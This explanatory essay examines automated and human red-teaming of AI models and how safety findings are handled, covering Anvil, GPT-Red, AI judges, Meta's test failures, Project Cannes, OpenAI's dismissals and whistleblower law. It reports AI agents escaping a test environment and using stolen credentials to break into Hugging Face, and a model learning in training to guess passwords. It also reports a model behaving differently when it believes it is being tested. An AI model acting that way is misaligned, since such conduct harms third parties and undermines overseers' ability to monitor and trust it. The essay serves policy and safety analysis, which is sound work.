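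OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company needed it because existing red-teaming methods couldn't keep up and its latest models had already mastered the common robustness tests. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. OpenAI also says that "intensive automated red-teaming" found general ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards, and that it then strengthened those safeguards. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran attacks from earlier tests and added new rounds with its latest automated attackers, alongside internal and external testing.

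Neither company appears to have published what share of its testing is still done by people. Anthropic says it still engages workers through data vendors for rating, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but gives no numbers.

Anthropic has even automated part of the reporting. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the system card's chapter on the new model's behaviour and access to internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misled readers. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but left out two observations related to an incident it did report. It added that the draft's list of the audit's weaknesses didn't mention thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two observations. The review gave readers criticisms they wouldn't otherwise have seen, though a developer's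 own model isn't an independent reviewer.

### Anvil against human testers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic compared human testers with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. 智东西 reported the results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) ("Anthropic's new AI hacker is here: it found a serious flaw with 1/235 of the requests humans needed").

| Area | Anvil | Human testers |
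|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards | Found a more serious weakness in 23 of 24 test combinations | Tied in the other one |
| Hacking safeguards | Got through in all 24 combinations of task and model, in 0.5 to 3.5 hours | No figure |
| Leaks of a model's reasoning | First substantial leak after 435 requests | About 102,200 requests |

In one bounty programme for biological safeguards, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight test questions and found a serious weakness on one and milder weaknesses on three. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil needed no more than 48 hours, and that its success let Anthropic bring forward a goal it had set for January 2027.

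Such contests are hard to judge fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human result can make automated attacks look better than they are. Comparing the severity of what each side found, as Anthropic did for biology, reduces this problem. Anvil's lead in the leak test is striking because automated systems usually need many more attempts than people, not fewer. But the paper also points out that a human attempt costs far more than an automated one, and to compare costs, a developer would need Anvil's computing bill as well as the testers' hours.

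An earlier comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), also favoured machines, though less completely. Automated approaches had higher success rates than people on most of its hacking challenges, especially those that called for a systematic search. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed a new idea. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so that human advantage may have shrunk.

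In Anthropic's biology test, Anvil and the bounty hunters both tried to get past an existing safeguard on prewritten questions. Anvil did better, which is strong evidence that a machine can outperform bounty hunters at that part of red teaming, but the result doesn't show that Anvil would have thought of a danger nobody had asked about.

### How often AI judges agree with people

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, checked its AI judge against six people. The 90 replies used for the check were split into three sets, and a different pair of people independently decided whether each reply in a set broke a particular rule. Across 180 comparisons, the judge agreed with the person 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The people agreed with each other on 88.9% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. On this task, replacing one of the two raters with the judge would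 have made little difference to the level of agreement.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports even better results from a smaller check, in which three people and two AI judges scored 80 samples from 1 to 5. On the models' final replies, a judge and a person gave the same score 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for two people.

These samples contained plenty of clear failures, whereas most safety tests turn up few. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful and that an AI judge gets 87% of both the harmful and the harmless ones right:

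| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful replies** | 174 | 26 |
| **Harmless replies** | 1,274 | 8,526 |

Seven out of eight flags would be false alarms, so the developer would need people, or a better second judge, to check the 1,448 flagged replies before publishing a count. The 26 failures the judge missed would be harder to find, because a reviewer would have to read about 330 passed replies to find one.

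A judge's mistakes may also be concentrated in particular subjects. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. A developer that checked its judge only on violent replies would therefore overestimate how well it recognises unsafe financial advice.

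### Do people remain necessary?

The best-known case for keeping people in red teaming comes from Microsoft's red team, which has automated a lot of its own work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's experience up to October 2024. Microsoft was releasing too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, free software that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores replies. PyRIT let the team cover more risks and repeat a test often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. But the team warned against using such tools to remove people from the process, arguing that red teaming needs human expertise, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence.

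The argument that testing needs human experts has weakened most since then. Microsoft's team found AI judges reliable on simple questions, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but thought only specialists could accurately judge replies about medicine, hacking or weapons. By September 2026, Astra had scored more than twice as high as virologists on SecureBio's questions. That doesn't prove it would notice a flaw in an unfamiliar plan, because the virologists had written questions with known answers. Oathout and colleagues still advise having cyber experts judge whether something an AI agent has built is dangerous.

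The evidence that AI models have the cultural knowledge for this work is encouraging but thin. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 replies from a safety test in South Asian languages. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64, and many of the disagreements were about borderline cases. GPT-4o is now a very old model, and newer ones may well do better, but developers have to use them to test in languages other than English. Anthropic admits that most sessions in its audit are in English, so the results underrepresent misbehaviour that is more common in other languages.

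Microsoft's team used the term "emotional intelligence" to cover questions such as "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?" Its testers posed as users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves, and the team was working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the model's replies. A model might learn to predict how most people would react to a reply, but nobody appears to have checked such predictions against the reactions of people in distress.

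Gillespie and colleagues doubt that anyone can ever fully automate "such peculiarly human judgments, about contentious and shifting topics", and add that the public's ethical standards also change. Their doubt is partly about what models can do, and claims of that kind have held up poorly in 2026. But it is also about who should decide. If a company's rules don't mention caste, an AI judge that follows them perfectly will allow every insult about caste. People who have suffered such insults, or know others who have, need a way to change the rules. A more capable model could suggest the change, but that wouldn't give those people a say.

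Developers have good evidence for their claim that AI models work faster, even at repairing models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. However, the experiment used failures that public tests could already measure, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress.

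The claim of wider coverage is harder to assess because a larger test can still miss the same things every time. Anthropic lists very long conversations, groups of models working together and impossible tasks among the possible gaps in its audit. It also says it made a mistake by checking some training exercises with older models, which weren't capable enough to find certain ways of cheating. During Mythos 5.1's training, staff reading the records noticed that some exercises were rewarding destructive actions. For example, when the model faced a login screen and had no password, it learned to guess one. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these problems if they get more computing time, so the lesson may be to use more computing time for automated checks as well as to keep people reading the records.

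More sessions also don't help if the model knows that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the sessions, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. Human testers can face the same problem when they use invented scenarios, so the remedy is to make tests more realistic, whether humans or models run them.

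At the end of 2026, developers no longer need people to carry out most attacks on a known safeguard or to make a first judgment on clear cases. The argument for using people is strongest where nobody has yet described what a failure would look like. A developer could test this argument by giving a new product to an automated system and to a varied group of outsiders, with no list of harms for either, and counting the serious problems that only one of them found.

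### Who gains and who loses

Automation can reduce people's exposure to disturbing material, but by less than one might expect from the number of automated sessions. In the example above, reviewers who checked every flagged reply would read 86% fewer replies but would still see 174 of the 200 harmful ones. About one in eight of the replies they read would be harmful, instead of one in fifty. Their exposure would fall substantially only if the judge decided the obvious cases by itself and people checked a sample.

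Red-teamers could benefit more, because they don't have to write as a child abuser when a model plays that role. This seems likely to help, given the evidence that moderators who see disturbing material more often tend to be more distressed, but nobody appears to have measured testers' health before and after a developer automated their work.

Contractors help to build their own replacements, as Sama's labellers and Anthropic's crowdworkers did when developers used their judgements to train programs that recognise harmful text. It is unclear how many testers have lost work as a result. Covalen laid off workers, but Meta and their union disagreed about the cause. Mercor's revenue was still growing fast in the first half of 2026, so demand for human data work as a whole hadn't collapsed. However, Mercor's clients may have paid human rates for some automated work, because contractors sometimes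 secretly use chatbots.

Researchers haven't yet documented whether the remaining AI testers get the worst cases, but that prediction follows from the arithmetic and from Meta's plan to keep people on the most severe material. Gillespie and colleagues also predict that automation will make those workers less visible and draw money away from their care. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws the same parallel with moderation and asks how automation will affect the way red-teamers develop their skills. If models take all the easy cases, newcomers may have nothing to learn on, and in a few years a developer could struggle to find anyone able to check the judge.

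Outside evaluators may also be at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI isn't releasing GPT-Red because it works too well. Withholding it is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also prevents independent testers from rerunning OpenAI's strongest attacks or finding out what those attacks miss. OpenAI could let a few trusted evaluators use GPT-Red on its own computers, without giving them a copy.

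## Acting on findings and answering for them

Finding a fault helps only if somebody acts on it, whether a person or an AI model found it. Suppose a gig worker testing the health chatbot finds that it recommends a dangerous dose to patients with both diabetes and asthma. She reports this to the data vendor, where a reviewer accepts or rejects the report. The vendor sends accepted reports to the developer's safety team, which decides how serious each fault is. Executives then decide whether to release the chatbot, and the developer publishes an account of its tests.

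### Where a finding can disappear

| Step | Who can drop the finding | Who can see that they dropped it | Who is mainly responsible in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The tester, by not reporting it | Anyone who later reads the log closely | The tester, but only for doing what her contract requires |
| Vendor's review | A reviewer or project manager | The tester, if the vendor tells her | The vendor, under its contract with the developer |
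| Safety team's assessment | The staff who rank findings | Colleagues who can open the records | The developer |
| Release decision | Executives | The safety team | The developer |
| Public report | Whoever writes or approves it | The safety team, and any outside evaluator who supplied the finding | The developer, if the report misleads people |

The last column is simplified, because contracts differ and courts have decided few cases about what chatbots say. But a patient who took the dangerous dose would be much more likely to sue the developer than the tester. Some laws also hold developers responsible for what they publish. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, wouldn't apply to a chatbot's advice on insulin, but it forbids developers of the most advanced models from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The largest developers can be fined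 up to $1 million for each violation.

Dropping a report is often the right decision. Thirty testers may have sent in the same fault, or a doctor may have checked the dose and found it safe. But a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether the report was dropped for a good reason. Managers can also discourage testers from writing findings down in the first place. Some red-teamers in China, for example, felt pressure to go easy on the engineers.

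Small losses at each step add up. If nine in ten serious findings got through each of the five steps, and the steps were independent, about 59% (0.9⁵) would reach the public report. The worst findings probably get through more often because they alarm everyone who reads them. Others may get through less often, since everyone handling them is working towards the same release date.

A developer could reduce these losses by giving each report a number that the tester, the vendor and the safety team can all look up, and by requiring anyone who closes a report to give a reason. The tester wouldn't need to know the developer's name. She would be able to see whether her attack still worked, which is a risk if she is dishonest. To limit that risk, the developer could wait to update her until it had fixed the fault.

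Executives can also receive a warning and not act on it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the incident on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers said two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

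The lawmakers cited The New York Times and added that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings in its answer to an earlier letter from Congress. On the day of their new letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that acting on the employees' warning could have made a difference, although a monitor is easier to build for an attack that has already happened.

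### Meta's failure rates in court

In June 2025, Meta recorded red-team test results showing that its AI had failed between 54.8% and 66.8% of the time, depending on the kind of harm. The public learned of these figures only through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused the company of failing to protect children.

Meta objected that such tests don't show what happens in ordinary use. That is true, because red-teamers choose the requests most likely to cause trouble. Suppose that a chatbot has ten million conversations a day and that one in 10,000 resembles the test. At Meta's failure rates, between 548 and 668 of those 1,000 conversations would go wrong. That is less than 0.01% of all conversations, so an ordinary user would probably never see a failure. But there would still be more than 500 failures a day, concentrated among people who raise dangerous subjects, such as children in trouble.

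A failure rate also doesn't show what the company did next. If a developer withholds or repairs a model that fails two-thirds of its tests, the tests have served their purpose. To judge whether they have, an outsider would need results from a second test, run on the version people used.

No American law required Meta to publish the figures in 2025, and SB 53 wouldn't clearly require it now, since that law is about catastrophes. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records, but it is a slow and haphazard way to inform parents. It may also discourage thorough testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly and writes down every failure gives future plaintiffs more to use than one that barely tests. If all developers had to publish comparable results, the careful ones would have less reason to fear their own records.

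### Project Cannes

Covalen's contractors posed as teenagers for Meta and produced findings about chatbots that Meta had no power to fix. The work, called Project Cannes, was still running on 21 April 2026, The Next Web reports. Their prompts included hundreds about suicide and self-harm in one spreadsheet, as well as hundreds about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance. One contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old who wanted to know where to buy pills. Contractors also uploaded images, including some of pills and knives, and copied the chatbots' replies into spreadsheets.

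Meta called the work a "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it doesn't train its own models on the results of such comparisons. Companies do compare their products with rivals'. Business Insider had reported, for example, that contractors for Google compared its chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's, then rewrote the Google chatbot's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's. But Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which organises public red teaming, disagreed that a long project with fake children's accounts was standard. After reviewing some of the prompts, she saw a "governance gray zone" in which companies could use safety as a pretext for anticompetitive behaviour.

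According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, the documents don't show what Meta did with the replies it collected. Meta might have used them to make its own chatbot safer, to argue that its rivals were no better, or both.

Meta didn't tell the three companies about the tests. Character.AI said the project violated its terms of service. OpenAI, whose terms prohibit safety testing it hasn't asked for, said it was looking into the matter. Google said it hadn't approved the tests but couldn't tell from the available information whether they broke its terms. It added that in its own checks, Gemini's replies had been in line with its policies.

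The companies have an interest in keeping rivals from testing their products, and their terms could also stop a children's charity from doing so. The stronger complaint is that Meta kept the results. If one of the chatbots told the supposed 13-year-old where to buy pills, the company that ran it could have used that conversation to fix the fault. Meta, as a competitor, had no duty to share the finding and might have benefited from withholding it.

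The contractors also took risks. Some feared that they might be creating or storing child abuse material. Two lawyers who specialise in online speech examined samples and thought that these didn't amount to soliciting such material or to illegal obscenity. But the lawyers saw only samples, and the contractors had sent tens of thousands of prompts without knowing what would come back. A contractor in that position should be able to find out who has checked that the work is legal, what to do with an illegal reply, and who will pay for a lawyer.

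A tester who creates an illegal image may be legally liable even if their intentions are good. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law so that authorised organisations could test whether AI models can produce images of child abuse. The change would protect testers by specifying in advance who may run the tests and under what conditions.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Working with outside evaluators can also end badly for employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had six days inside the company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). METR published a detailed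 report in late August.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that there had been several violations and that they went beyond work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't publish the details (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

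The researchers gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They argued that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation after the investigation had begun. This conflicts with OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear. Outsiders could test both claims if OpenAI published the rules as they stood in August.

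Each researcher described a different reason for losing the job. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, without giving examples, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked its secrets, and he denied sharing any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

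Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT hadn't done so. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access. If that is accurate, OpenAI knew about the problem because she had reported it.

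More of OpenAI's suspicions emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a September news article about Astra's design, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and found that some of their messages to him were set to disappear.

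Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people in security use them routinely. Once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what was in them. The three deny being the source of the article. They wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a secrecy rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people who have been inconvenient. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

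The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of four groups it invited to work inside the company in November. The fear about access was more justified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the November programme as much more restrictive.

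### Do whistleblower laws cover contractors?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at work, and many countries forbid employers to punish people for it. These laws differ over whether a contractor counts:

| Law | Does it protect contractors? | Whom can they tell? | What can they report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
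| New York's RAISE Act | It has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects many independent contractors | A supervisor or a public body | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Yes, including self-employed people and the staff of subcontractors | The company, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 |

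SB 53 therefore leaves out most of the testers a developer doesn't employ. Even an evaluator who spends months inside OpenAI still works for another organisation. The law also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm would struggle to show that the risk meets that definition.

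SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever made the report. Employees can then notice if the company drops a warning. All testers could use such a channel, and developers are free to open it to their vendors' workers.

The RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced models, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but since 2022 the whistleblower protections in the state's labour law have covered independent contractors who do work for a business and aren't employers themselves. A red-teamer in Brooklyn could therefore have more protection than one in San Francisco. It is unclear whether she could use it against a developer whose name she doesn't know, and courts don't appear to have considered the question for AI testers.

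The EU directive suits outsourced work best. It covers people who work under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier, and it treats the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. If a worker reports a breach and then loses work, the company has to prove it had another reason. That would help a gig worker whose vendor quietly stops sending her tasks. NDAs don't override these rights. But the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe a company broke the law, and a high failure rate isn't necessarily illegal. A tester in Nairobi would also struggle to rely on European rules.

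It isn't clear that any of this would have helped the three OpenAI researchers, because METR and Redwood are private third parties. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI whom Nolan quotes, said that Californian law protects people who tell the government, law enforcement or others within their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He thought this was probably right.

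OpenAI had assigned Korbak to talk to METR, so his case also doesn't fit the usual idea of whistleblowing. He needed to know in advance which subjects he could discuss and who could approve an exception. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to write such rules for everyone who works with outside safety groups.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has also tried to make outside evaluation a normal part of releasing a powerful model. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a society-wide risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

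They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including access to versions with fewer safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules, for example by leaving users' data alone. A developer can ask an evaluator to delay publishing, but normally for no more than 30 business days. These terms are much closer to a right to publish than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, which set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication.

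OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Even if Meta had signed, its June 2025 results might not have become public. The code focuses on dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and gives much less coverage to a chatbot's conversations with a troubled teenager. It also lets developers choose their own evaluators before release, so a developer could pick ones it expects to be lenient.

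### Three proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed regular audits, a common system for reporting flaws, and legal protection for independent testers. The table gives the likely effect of each on the three cases. These effects are inferred, since nobody has tried any of the remedies at full scale.

| Remedy | Meta's test results | Project Cannes | OpenAI's dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | An auditor could have read them and checked whether Meta fixed the faults | An auditor could have asked why Meta didn't warn its rivals | Clearer rules about what staff may tell auditors |
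| Flaw reporting | Little effect, because Meta already knew | Rivals could have received the worst replies and fixed their chatbots | Little effect, because the dispute wasn't about an unreported flaw |
| Legal protection for testers | Outsiders could have run similar tests on Meta's public chatbots | Possible protection for the contractors, if Meta had reported the faults | None, because the three were employees |

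### Audits

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan for checking the leading developers' safety practices. Auditors would test models, as ordinary evaluators do, and also use non-public internal records to check whether the company does what it claims. The plan has four levels of assurance, from examining particular systems for a limited time to checking continuously and being able to detect a company trying to deceive the auditors.

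For the health chatbot, an auditor could pick 50 reports at random from the vendor's records and trace each one through the safety team to the release decision. If five of them disappeared from the records without explanation, the auditor would know that the process was losing findings, even if the chatbot performed well. This check requires access to both companies' records, and it could still miss a fault that the tester never reported.

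OpenAI's November programme goes part of the way towards such an audit. Its participants are METR, Apollo, the research non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

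Apollo also got OpenAI to agree that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator with this right may be able to tell readers what it couldn't look at, even when it can't publish a finding. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. The protocol for conversations with employees came too late for Korbak, who had disagreed with OpenAI on that subject.

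In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention the promise and presented the programme as fulfilling a separate commitment, the White House Accord. Both the praise and the criticism seem right. Six people with four months can learn far more than Apollo could in its three days with Astra, but OpenAI agreed with them in advance on what they could examine. An auditor looking for dropped findings needs to be able to follow one into parts of the company that it hadn't planned to show.

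Developers can object that auditors would learn their most valuable secrets and might leak them. OpenAI's leak inquiry shows how seriously it takes that danger. After the dismissals, it said its work depended on "a high degree of trust". Having auditors work on the developer's computers and take no copies would reduce the risk. Audits can also delay a release, and the auditors may have no agreed standard to judge against.

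The objection is weaker for records of what happened to testers' reports. An auditor can establish that a company closed a report without giving a reason, and publish how often that happened, without revealing how the company's models work. Developers would still have influence over the result if they chose and paid their auditors, so it would be better for a regulator or an independent fund to choose and pay them.

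### Reporting flaws

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have proposed FLARE-AI, a common way to report faults. It would help people who find a fault in a product and don't know whom to tell. Longpre and other researchers had set out the reasoning in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted standard report forms, developers that accept reports about all kinds of flaws, and a central body that passes each report to everyone it affects. Software companies already share information about security weaknesses in a similar way.

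A central body would be particularly useful when models share a fault. If a prompt gets five companies' chatbots to explain how to hide an eating disorder, a tester today would have to find five different forms and might have to explain the problem five times. Under a common system, she would send one report. Each company would know its rivals had received it too, so a company that did nothing would look worse than those that acted.

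Such a system would have made the biggest difference to Project Cannes. Covalen's staff could have sent the most dangerous replies to OpenAI, Google and Character.AI while Meta kept its overall comparison. But they would have needed Meta's permission, and a voluntary system wouldn't have forced Meta to help its competitors. A stronger rule would require anyone who runs a large test on another company's product to report serious dangers. That rule would need a definition of "serious", and companies might respond by testing their rivals less.

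Developers can reasonably object that open reporting would bring in thousands of duplicates, complaints and chatbot-written reports. Sorting them would leave safety teams less time for repairs. AI models could do much of the sorting, though they too could discard a real finding. Publishing a flaw too early also helps attackers, so reports need a period of secrecy with a deadline. Without the deadline, a developer could leave the flaw unfixed for as long as nobody else knew about it.

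### Legal protection for independent testers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who follows certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise independent researchers that they won't sue them over honest safety research or close their accounts for it. A researcher who loses access can't finish the work, even if the developer doesn't sue.

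OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing shows the need for this. A university team that asked ChatGPT about self-harm from a teenager's account might breach the same terms as Meta's contractors did, even though it planned to publish the results. The team could ask for permission, but OpenAI would then control who tests its product. Independent researchers can also embarrass a company into disclosing more. Nolan reports that OpenAI had known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and that the public learned of it only when independent researchers revealed it.

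Researchers are hard to tell apart from people who want the harmful answer. Someone who asks a chatbot how to groom a child can claim to be red-teaming it, so developers have good reason not to protect everyone who calls themselves a researcher. They could ask testers to register beforehand and report what they find, and have someone outside the company hear appeals from rejected applicants. Registration would exclude some amateurs, including the kind of people who found many of the early attacks on chatbots for fun.

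Meta would probably not have qualified for such protection, since it hid the tests from its competitors and kept the results. Its contractors have a better claim to it, because they neither designed the project nor decided who would see the replies. A safe harbour could protect workers who follow a client's instructions in good faith and leave the client responsible for them.
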